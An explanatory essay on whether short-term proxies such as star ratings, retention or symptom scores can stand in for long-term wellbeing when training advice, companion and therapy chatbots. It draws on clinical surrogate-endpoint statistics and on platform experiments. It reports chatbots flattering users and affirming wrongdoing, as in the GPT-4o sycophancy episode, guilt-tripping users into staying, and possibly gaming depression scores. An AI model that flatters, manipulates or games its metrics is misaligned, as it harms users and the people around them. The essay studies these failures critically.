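A few months before the preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had proposed a strict standard for surrogates. If a treatment has no effect on the later outcome, a test on the surrogate should find no effect either, and vice versa. To make this usable, let $x$ be the treatment, $S(t)$ the history of the surrogate up to time $t$, and $\lambda_T$ the rate at which patients die (or reach whatever the true outcome is). The criterion has two parts:

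$$\lambda_T\{t; S(t), x\} = \lambda_T\{t; S(t)\} \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_T\{t; S(t)\} \neq \lambda_T(t).$$

The equality means that patients with the same surrogate history die at the same rate regardless of treatment. The inequality means that the death rate depends on the surrogate. For the equality to hold in the arrhythmia trial, patients whose irregular heartbeats were equally well suppressed would have had to die at the same rate on the drug as off it.

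For the advice chatbot, the company could compare users of the old and new versions who gave the same stars over their first month. If stars are an equally good proxy for both versions, the two groups should pay off their debts at the same rate. They probably wouldn't if the new version had earned some of its stars by flattery.

Prentice's criterion is hard to meet. He considers using a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis are in little danger, yet narrow enough that screening makes no further difference to the survival of women with it. He also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate in a trial of blood-pressure drugs but useless in a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Similarly, evidence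 that stars are a good guide to changes in the chatbot's layout doesn't show that they are a good guide to changes in its tone.

Surrogates can also fail when they respond as intended. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments. Cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths rose by 1%. When Scandinavian researchers tested simvastatin, a newer drug, cholesterol fell by 25% and total deaths fell by 30%. Cholesterol fell in both cases, so checking only for a drop would not have shown which treatment reduced total deaths.

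### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia named the general problem the "surrogate paradox" in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). It occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy the standard statistical definitions.

Tyler VanderWeele later described three ways it can arise. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents them as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate, and the company can ask them about its calmness score.

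A treatment that improves the proxy could still harm people by another route. Warm replies may calm users and make it easier for them to open their bills. But the same replies may also persuade some users to put off ringing the bank, and that delay could do more harm than the calm does good. The heart drugs may have caused harm in a similar way, though Fleming and DeMets can only speculate about the mechanism.

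A surrogate and an outcome may go together because something else affects both. For example, people with secure jobs may be calmer and also better able to clear their debts. In that case, making someone calmer might not help her clear her debts, because it wouldn't give her a secure job.

A treatment can improve the surrogate on average and still worsen the outcome, if the surrogate improves mainly in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. Suppose the new version makes the 80% of users who are financially comfortable two points calmer, and the 20% who are in serious debt one point less calm. Calm has no effect on the comfortable users' later life satisfaction, but each point of calm adds a point of later satisfaction for users in debt. On average, calm rises by 1.4 points and later satisfaction falls by 0.2.

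If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", the company can be more confident in its surrogate, though this is a judgement call. "Probably not" is harder to defend when a model is trained on the surrogate, because training rewards anything that raises the score, even if it has no effect on the outcome or makes it worse.

### Combining early measures into an index

A single early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does, so economists have combined several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use two sets of data. In an experiment, researchers know who got the treatment $W$ and have early measures $S$ and background characteristics $X$, but not the long-term outcome $Y$. In older records they have $S$, $X$ and $Y$. They use the records to predict the outcome from the early measures,

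$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x],$$

and call this prediction the surrogate index. If assignment was random, the estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

Suppose the company's records show that users who had made a budget by the end of their first month owed £400 less six months later than similar users who had not, and that phoning a creditor was associated with a further £600 less debt. In a randomised test, a new version of the product raises the share of users who make a budget by 10 percentage points and the share who phone a creditor by 5 percentage points. The index predicts that average debt will fall by $0.10 \times 400 + 0.05 \times 600 = £70$.

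The method requires three assumptions. *Unconfoundedness* means that treated and untreated people in the experiment who have the same background do not differ in other ways that affect the results. *Surrogacy*, a version of the Prentice criterion, means that once we know someone's early measures and background, knowing whether they were treated does not help predict the outcome. *Comparability* means that the early measures predict the outcome in the same way in the old records and in the experiment.

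Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California with nine years of follow-up. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and tried to predict them from its early results and the records of three other sites. Six quarters of data were enough to closely estimate the nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. They suggest building a library of indices that have passed this kind of check.

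Nobody had tuned the job-training programme to raise that index, which did not exist at the time. If the company trains its chatbot on the index itself, each assumption comes under strain:

- Unconfoundedness fails if the company lets the chatbot decide who gets what. A chatbot rewarded for a high index may offer budgeting help to the users likeliest to accept it, who might have paid off their debts anyway. Comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate the benefit. Random assignment to whole versions of the chatbot solves this.
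- Surrogacy fails if training finds an effect on debt that the early measures miss. The chatbot might get users to ring their creditors by suggesting that they borrow from relatives first.
- Comparability fails if the early measures stop meaning what they used to. In the old records, a user who made a budget had usually sat down and worked through her spending. If the trained chatbot writes one for anybody who mentions money, the share with budgets might rise by 50 points and the index would predict £200 less debt, when most users have never opened the file.

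Random assignment does not guarantee the last two assumptions. Surrogacy also can't be tested with the two datasets the method uses, as Athey and colleagues acknowledge, so the company can check it only by collecting the later outcome in the experiment too. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) adds that hidden differences between people can make an index overestimate long-term effects even if the treatment affects the later outcome only through the early measures.

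*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, gives a simple example of how a proxy can stop predicting a later outcome. A platform notices that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. It then starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, and activity on day 7 stops being a sign of lasting interest.

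Still, an index can remain accurate under some optimisation. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a customer-targeting policy fitted to a surrogate index and then checked against actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimate of the treatment effect was indistinguishable from the actual effect. A policy fitted directly to revenue from the first one to six months did not perform detectably better than the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between the index-based policy and one fitted to the true outcome had little statistical power. Choosing whom to target also gives a system far fewer ways to distort a measure than writing every word of a conversation does.

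### Comparing effects across past experiments

A company that runs many A/B tests can check whether the changes that raised its proxy also raised the later outcome. This is different from checking whether people who score high on the proxy also score high on the outcome. The table gives the true effects of six invented changes to the advice chatbot, in standard deviations (SD).

| Invented test | Correlation across users, stars and later wellbeing | Effect on stars | Effect on wellbeing after six months |
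|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer tone | 0.42 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Agrees with users more often | 0.38 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Clearer layout | 0.36 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Faster replies | 0.41 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Asks about debts before advising | 0.44 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Refers people to a free debt service | 0.39 | −0.06 | +0.02 |

In every test, users who gave more stars were better off six months later, perhaps because people with secure incomes give more generous ratings. But across the tests, the correlation between a change's effect on stars and its effect on how well off users were six months later is about −0.6. Shipping the change that earned the most stars would leave the company's users slightly worse off.

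In practice the company sees only estimates of these effects, and it makes both estimates from the same people. If the new version happens to get more of the cheerful, well-off users, its stars and its wellbeing scores will both look too good. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, writes the result as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{estimated effects}) = \mathrm{Cov}(\text{true effects}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\text{sampling errors}).$$

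Suppose the company runs many tests like the six above with 500 users in each group. The covariance of the true effects is −0.0011. With a correlation of 0.4 across users, the covariance of the sampling errors is $0.4 \times 2/500 = 0.0016$. The covariance of the estimated effects is the sum of the two, +0.0005, so their correlation would be about 0.1, although the correlation of the true effects is −0.6. Even A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version and there are no true effects, would produce a correlation of 0.4.

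The company can estimate the shared error and subtract it. It can also split the users in each test at random, estimate the effect on stars from one half and the effect on wellbeing from the other, and compare the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are then independent, so they don't create a false relationship between the effects.

However, correcting for shared error can make the ranking of proxies less accurate. Provenzano used 262 experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando to rank 69 candidate proxies for customer lifetime value. In simulations based on these experiments, ranking the candidates without any correction put a random pair in the right order 82% of the time. A method that removed all the shared error and rescaled the result did so 64% of the time. A mild correction, which adjusted only for noise in the proxy's own effects, was the most accurate at 85%.

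This happened because at Zalando the metrics that correlated most with lifetime value across customers also tended to be the ones whose treatment effects tracked it. Subtracting the shared error therefore narrowed the gaps between good and bad candidates but left the noise from having few experiments unchanged. When Provenzano rebuilt the simulation without shared error, the uncorrected ranking fell to 60% and all but one of the corrected methods beat it.

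The advice company needs to know whether raising stars helps or harms people. It should correct for shared error, because the relationship across users in its tests has the wrong sign, and an uncorrected estimate can have the wrong sign too. Even with that correction, the data may reveal little. In Provenzano's archive of 262 experiments, only about a tenth of the variation in measured effects on lifetime value came from real effects. A few experiments dominated, so for a typical candidate the archive carried about as much information as ten experiments.

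### What the platforms found

Short tests often agree with longer ones. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tested the surrogate index on past experiments at Netflix and reports that in 95% of them, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months. Some of that agreement may come from changes that made no detectable difference at either point. The paper concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more and faster tests outweighs the reliability lost by not measuring long-term effects.

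*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), a paper from Google, describes how to combine several early metrics into one score, using past tests to choose the weights. The best weights depend on the size of the next test. A small test needs a metric that responds quickly, while a large one can use a slower metric that follows the long-term outcome more closely.

Google's work on advertising is probably the best example of long-run testing that produced a usable proxy. More adverts on a search page bring in more money at first, but users may learn to ignore them. In 2015 Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang described how they measured this learning. They showed randomly chosen users more or fewer adverts for weeks, then showed everybody the same adverts and compared how often the groups clicked. Any difference had to come from what users had learned. They found that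 the relevance of the adverts and the quality of the pages they linked to drove the learning, and built a model that predicted the long-term effect from metrics available in a short test. Google then halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages.

That proxy worked because the team measured the long-term effect directly before relying on a prediction of it. But the outcome was clicks on adverts, which Google could observe for every user. The Netflix and Google studies don't show that a short-term measure can predict wellbeing.

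The experts at the workshop mostly agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Their exceptions matter for any company that trains on engagement or ratings, because several involve the quality of what people see:

- Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures. After two years they were less active.
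- Facebook sent some users only the notifications most relevant to them. They spent less time on the site at first, but more after a year.
- YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was above that of the comparison group.

A system trained on short-term reactions is likely to make many changes of this kind at once, so the rarity of reversals in ordinary product tests offers only weak reassurance about it. Sigerson and colleagues also note that platforms tend to end tests early when the results are obviously bad, so the archive of long tests contains few harmful changes to learn from.

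### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of evidence a company might offer for its proxy differ a good deal in strength. The table runs from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| People who give more stars do better later | That stars and the outcome are unrelated | That income or temperament explains both |
| The same person does better after months when she gives more stars | Lasting differences between people | That an event such as a pay rise explains both |
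| Past randomised changes that raised stars also raised the outcome | Confounding, for changes of that kind | That training will find a different way to raise stars |
| A system trained on stars improves an outside measure in a randomised trial | Average harm at that pressure and over that period | A reversal under harder optimisation or later on |
| The same, at higher pressure and after months | A reversal within the range tested | Harm beyond that range, to small groups or to non-users |

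A correlation across people is still useful for shortlisting metrics. At Zalando, it helped predict which metrics would track the outcome in experiments. But it can't justify training on a metric. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, researchers compared the true long-term effects of advertising with estimates from non-experimental data. Even methods that followed the same people over time were often biased, and some estimates had the wrong sign.

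Companies probably offer the third kind of evidence more often than they should. Meta's success in predicting hearts for its earlier chatbots is at best evidence of this kind, since hearts are not an outside measure. The step from the third kind to the fourth is the largest in the table, because only the fourth tests what happens when a system has been trained to raise the proxy.

### How many people and how long

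With equal groups, a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations, the number of people needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}.$$

For $d = 0.05$ this gives about 6,300. An effect that small is still worth detecting because it is close to the 0.06 SD gain in emotional state from six weeks without Facebook, and it adds up over millions of users. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed.

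| What the trial must detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| An average difference of 0.05 SD | 6,300 |
| The same, if 30% drop out | 9,000 |
| The same among the 20% of users in serious debt | 31,400 |
| A rise in a severe harm from 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |

The company can measure wellbeing with fewer people if it also asks the same questions before the trial. If people's answers before and after correlate at 0.5, adjusting for the earlier answers removes a quarter of the variance, and 4,700 people per arm are enough to detect a difference of 0.05 SD. The arrhythmia trial produced a clear result with fewer than 1,500 patients only because the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

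How long the trial has to run depends on how quickly people respond. Participants at the workshop said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it, a three-month test 88% and a six-month test 98%. Debts and family relationships may change more slowly than visits to a website.

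If the company updates its chatbot every few weeks, the results of a six-month trial will come from a mixture of versions that it no longer offers. The company should keep one group on a fixed version for the whole trial. It should also make sure that neither arm's chatbot learns from the other arm's conversations, since such learning would make the versions more alike.

### Who is missing from the results

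Suppose the company enrols 1,000 people in each arm. After six months, 700 users of the new version answer the survey, and 60% of them have reduced their debts. Of the 800 users of the old version who answer, 55% have reduced theirs. The new version seems to be five points better, but people whose debts have grown may be the least willing to reply. If every nonrespondent in the old version's group had reduced their debts and none in the new version's group had, the new version would be 22 points worse. If every nonrespondent in the new version's group had and none in the old version's group had, it would be 28 points better.

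These extremes are unlikely, but a smaller difference could also erase the new version's advantage. If the non-responders on the old version did as well as those who replied, the advantage disappears once the non-responders on the new version have a success rate of 43% instead of 60%, which is quite possible. The company can reduce the problem by getting consent at the start to look up everyone's credit records, and by paying interviewers to track down a random sample of people who didn't reply. It must count everyone it assigned, including people who stopped using the chatbot in the first week.

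A trial that measures only users also misses effects on other people. If the chatbot encourages a woman to cut off her brother, her stress may fall while his rises. If it helps users get scarce appointments with a free debt adviser, others may wait longer. The company could ask each user to invite a relative to take a separate survey, though relatives who have fallen out with the user will be hard to reach.

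For effects that spread through a community, the company can assign whole towns to one version or the other and survey a sample of all residents. This requires more people, because residents of one town resemble each other. With $m$ people surveyed per town and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the sample has to grow by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For 100 people per town and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is almost three, which raises the sample from 6,300 people per arm to about 18,700.

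Before the trial, a company should also name the few subgroups it has most reason to worry about, such as people in serious debt and people who use the chatbot every night, and recruit enough of them to get an answer. If it instead looks at twenty groups after the trial, it can expect about one to show a "significant" result by chance.

Even a large trial may be too small to measure rare, severe harm such as suicide or eviction. If none of 6,300 users suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,100 (a standard rule divides three by the number of people observed). With 10 million users, a harm at that rate would affect nearly 5,000 people. The company therefore has to investigate individual cases as well, give relatives and doctors a way to report serious incidents, and read the conversations that preceded them. These cases can show how a harm comes about, though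 not how common it is, and the company has reason enough to act if the chatbot repeatedly gives a dangerous reply.

### Results that should stop deployment

The company should write its stopping rules before the trial starts and assign people whose bonuses don't depend on star ratings to apply them. For the advice chatbot, the rules might look like this.

| Result | What the company does |
|---|---|
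| Debts or life satisfaction are worse, and the 95% interval excludes zero | Withdraws the new version |
| Stars rise, but the interval for either outside measure includes a loss of more than 0.05 SD | Does not release it beyond the trial |
| The average improves, but people in serious debt do worse | Withdraws it for them, or for everyone if it can't identify them reliably |
| Severe harms reach a limit agreed in advance | Pauses the new version at once and investigates |
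| Under 80% of people have follow-up data, or the arms differ by more than 5 points | Treats the trial as inconclusive |

The numbers are a matter of judgement. The second rule stops a company from getting approval by enrolling too few people, since a small trial will often miss harm that exists. Companies will probably resist this rule the most, because it blocks a popular version without proof that it harms anyone. If the new version makes no difference, the company needs about 6,300 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.05 SD.

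Checking the results repeatedly increases the chance of a false alarm. When there is no difference, five equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level, produce at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. Researchers running medical trials usually require stronger evidence at early looks. The company should do the same before it claims a benefit, but it can accept more false alarms about severe harm, since a needless pause costs it some weeks of revenue and people may die if it misses a real signal.

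Only people in the trial should get the new version until the six-month results arrive. If the company withdraws it, a better star rating does not justify bringing it back. The next version needs its own trial, because the change meant to remove the harm may also alter whatever helped people.

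## Applying the tests to advice, companionship and therapy chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI did much of what the hypothetical advice company would be tempted to do. It added users' ratings to ChatGPT's training, saw good results in a short test, released the new version to everyone and withdrew it within days.

### Ratings as a proxy for good advice

The update changed GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The usual name for this is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising someone more than the facts justify.

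One of the changes was an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered it useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to worsen the sycophancy in some cases. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. In a comment reprinted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, said that including thumbs-up data at all is risky.

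Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, as did a small user trial that compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have backed them up, and it released the model because users seemed to like it. The user trial was very unlikely to give a different result, because it used the same thumbs ratings that OpenAI had just added to training and two closely related measures. None of these was an independent check on the training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

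Sycophancy matters more if it changes how people behave. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

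Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. After a single interaction with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship, and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and preferred it. A company that trained on their ratings would therefore have favoured the model that made them less willing to repair their relationships.

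Participants reported these intentions just after a chat, and some may have apologised a week later anyway. Strangers on Reddit may also be blunter than a friend would be, which would make the 49% look worse than it is. But the experiments do identify an omitted feature, since much of the harm from bad advice falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never rates it.

Some chatbot advice is good. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked teachers, counsellors, coaches and others with experience of giving advice to compare four replies to each of 50 Reddit posts from people struggling with self-discipline, without telling them who had written the replies. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both outranked the best human comment, and the gap widened when raters considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o also beat the newer GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy. However, the raters were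 predicting long-term benefit, and the researchers did not follow up with the people who had asked for help.

### What happened to people who followed the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British adults and followed up with them two to three weeks later. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. They were split into eight groups, each with different instructions for the chatbot. A ninth group, the control, talked to the chatbot about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up.

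By the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Among people who rated their problem as very serious, 62% had. Advice-following rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the chatbot had access to personal details, and people who got this personalised advice also reported higher wellbeing than those who got general advice. But people who received advice felt worse immediately after the conversation, and at follow-up they had no detectable gain in wellbeing compared with the hobby group.

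That temporary dip is a reason not to train on users' mood at the end of a chat. Talking about a debt is less pleasant than talking about gardening, even if it is more useful, so a chatbot trained on mood would learn to steer users away from subjects like debt. Whether users act on the advice would also be a poor proxy, since most people did act on it and it made no detectable difference to their wellbeing.

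The null result doesn't rule out a benefit. If the nine groups were of equal size, the control group had about 255 people, and the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.19 SD (somewhat less after adjusting for earlier answers). It could easily have missed a gain as large as the 0.09 SD from a month without Facebook. A general wellbeing scale may also miss a specific benefit, such as a better-managed knee injury. The control group also talked to a chatbot, and 59.5% of them said they had followed its advice, so the trial didn't compare either group with people who had no chatbot.

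*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice from an AI system that justified it badly. This reluctance gives people some protection against systems that justify their advice badly, but less against those that training has made better at sounding reasonable.

### Why ratings miss some harms and catch others

Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by their "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. In severe cases, Claude agreed that a user's family was spying on them, called a partner "toxic", or wrote every romantic message for a user to send word for word.

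Severe potential was rare. The most common form, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, though at that rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. A developer that reports one average across all uses will therefore make its personal advice look safer than it is.

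To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for both disempowerment potential and signs that the harm had occurred.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential of any of the three forms | Higher |
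| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs of a value judgement that was not the user's own | Much lower |
| Signs of an action against the user's values | Much lower |

The difference between the last three rows comes largely from whether users knew that something had gone wrong. Signs of a distorted action or value judgement often included regret, but most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and went on believing them. A woman who sends her brother a cold message written by the chatbot, and later tells it that the message didn't sound like her, will probably give a thumbs-down. If the chatbot has instead falsely convinced her that her brother is stealing from their mother, she will probably rate it well, because she thinks it has helped her see the truth.

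Ratings can therefore reveal harm that people notice, but a response can still be rated highly if its harm goes unnoticed. Even a perfect predictor of this woman's rating would score the false accusation highly. The low ratings for regretted actions may also make thumbs ratings look more useful than they are, because the classifiers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a message a month later is unlikely to reopen the old chat to say so.

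Developers could train a chatbot on thumbs-down ratings alone, which are more informative than thumbs-up ratings. But people also give a thumbs-down to chatbots that contradict them, so a chatbot trained this way would probably still learn to agree too much.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their data. They studied only Claude, looked at single conversations without following users over time, and relied on classifiers that sometimes make mistakes. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who leave ratings may not be typical users. The researchers also allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, though the pattern was consistent across all subject areas.

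They also tested whether a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness has the same fault. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each and selected the ones the reward model scored highest. Selecting more strictly for high scores did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. A mixed objective therefore seems safer than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, but this one didn't correct the problem. The prompts were artificial and the grader was noisy, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

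Personal advice passes the measurability check, because debts, apologies and later satisfaction can all be measured. Thumbs ratings fail as a signal of good advice, because people reward agreement and can't penalise errors they don't see. The ratings also leave out everyone except the user. Evidence that a sycophantic chatbot makes people surer of themselves suggests that it can influence the people rating it within one conversation. No developer in these studies has established how much weight on ratings is safe, and the GPT-4o update suggests that ratings can have too much weight even as one addition to a mixture of rewards. Nobody has yet applied the last check to ratings-trained advice, because Luettgau and colleagues tested one existing model and did not compare versions trained with and without ratings.

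### Retention as a proxy for companionship

Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship, romance or role-play. Their makers earn money from subscriptions and attention, so they have good reason to track return visits and session length. But these measures don't distinguish users who leave because the app helped them from users who leave because it bored them. Suppose 1,000 lonely people try a companion app. One version helps 150 of them make enough friends that they stop using it, and another 250 leave out of boredom. A second version helps nobody make friends, and 250 leave out of boredom. The first version keeps 60% of its users and the second keeps 75%. A company that selects for retention will choose the second, because it counts the 150 people who made friends as lost users.

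Training on session length also rewards a chatbot for making it difficult to leave. In 2025 Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In roughly two in five, the chatbot tried to keep the user talking, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did. This doesn't show that the companies trained for these replies, since a model could have learned them from romantic fiction, but that objective would clearly favour them.

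Evidence on heavy use is harder to interpret. In a four-week trial with 981 people in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the reverse.

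Sharma and colleagues found a similar mixture among people who rely on Claude. In conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependency, most users had some human support but found it lacking. About a quarter had no functioning support because friends and family were absent, estranged or unwelcome. Strongly attached users most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist, and romantic relationships with it were also common.

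Those figures also suggest why some people may benefit. For a housebound man whose friends have died, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be television. In separate experiments, De Freitas and other co-authors found that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness, at least for a while. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and reached people who had chosen to keep using the app, but their answers shouldn't be dismissed. On the other side, families have sued Character.AI over the deaths of teenagers, and in November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

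The month-long trials of relationship-seeking chatbots found no gain in emotional or social health on average, but the chatbots could still have helped isolated people and harmed people who would otherwise have called a friend.

Retention is a poor signal for companionship because it doesn't distinguish someone who is thriving from someone who can't leave. It also omits the user's other relationships, which compete with the app for time, and the app can raise it by making people more attached. Predicting retention perfectly would fix none of these problems, so it is structurally unsuited to this use. A different proxy might still work for companionship. A company could limit daily use and judge new versions by users' loneliness and time spent with other people three months later, with separate results for users who have nobody else. It would have to accept that some of the users it helps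 most will leave.

### Therapy and coaching

Therapy has a better starting point than advice or companionship. Patients arrive with a problem that clinicians can name, researchers have spent decades testing the questionnaires that measure it, and therapists expect patients to stop coming once treatment succeeds.

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in 2025. They recruited 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 had access to the chatbot while the other 104 waited for it. The table gives the average change in symptom scores, with depression measured on the 27-point PHQ-9.

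| Outcome | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression after 4 weeks | −6.1 | −2.6 |
| Depression after 8 weeks | −7.9 | −4.2 |
| Anxiety after 4 weeks | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Anxiety after 8 weeks | −3.2 | −1.1 |

In the Therabot group, depression scores fell by more than the five-point threshold for a meaningful improvement. The difference between the groups was smaller, at about 3.5 points, because people on the waiting list improved too. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed at risk or the chatbot gave inappropriate advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with human supervision, and an unsupervised one might do worse.

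Flourish is a coaching app for people who aren't necessarily ill. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how users feel, talks with them and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or join a waiting list. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 SD. Their loneliness fell faster, and their resilience and sense of belonging increased. Mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing held steady in this group but declined among students on the waiting list.

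The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or academic confidence. Cachia and colleagues attribute this to a sample that was mostly well and to light use of the app. The positive results are also individually weak, because none of the differences in trend between the groups would remain statistically significant after a simple correction for testing eight main outcomes. The differences all point the same way, except for negative feelings, where there was essentially no difference. Only 43% of students used the app as often as asked throughout the study. By week six, 74% of the app group and 70% of the waiting list were still answering surveys, and 66% of all students completed all four surveys.

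Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and De Freitas advises the company and owns shares in it. The public data and preregistered hypotheses make this less worrying, but an independent team should repeat the study.

Both trials used waiting lists as the comparison, which tends to make a treatment look more effective than it is, because people given a new app expect to feel better while those on the list know they have been given nothing. Luettgau and colleagues used a second chatbot conversation as their comparison and found no lasting difference. Their result doesn't contradict the others, since a single chat is a much weaker treatment than weeks of therapy, but it is a reason to compare therapy chatbots with an equally attentive chatbot that offers no therapy.

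Neither trial tested a proxy objective. The Dartmouth team trained Therabot to imitate dialogues that experts had written, and Flourish ran on OpenAI's models with instructions written by psychologists. Sunnie adjusts its style based on users' ratings of their conversations, but not on the wellbeing scores in the trial. The trials are good evidence about two finished products, but they don't show what would happen if a developer used falling PHQ-9 scores as a reward.

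Patients' average PHQ-9 score could improve without the patients getting better. One item asks about thoughts of self-harm. If a chatbot gives the same list of crisis numbers whenever a patient reports such thoughts, some patients will stop reporting them, and their scores will improve. A chatbot could also persuade people that exhaustion is normal for parents of small children, which might lower the score without lowering the exhaustion, or it could annoy the most depressed patients until they leave. Developers could catch some of these problems by having someone who hasn't seen the chats conduct clinical interviews, and by following up with everyone who dropped out.

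Using the score to choose between a few finished versions would be much safer than training on it, but the winner would still need a second trial. With 100 patients per version and a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest-scoring of four equally good versions will seem, on average, about 0.6 points better than it is.

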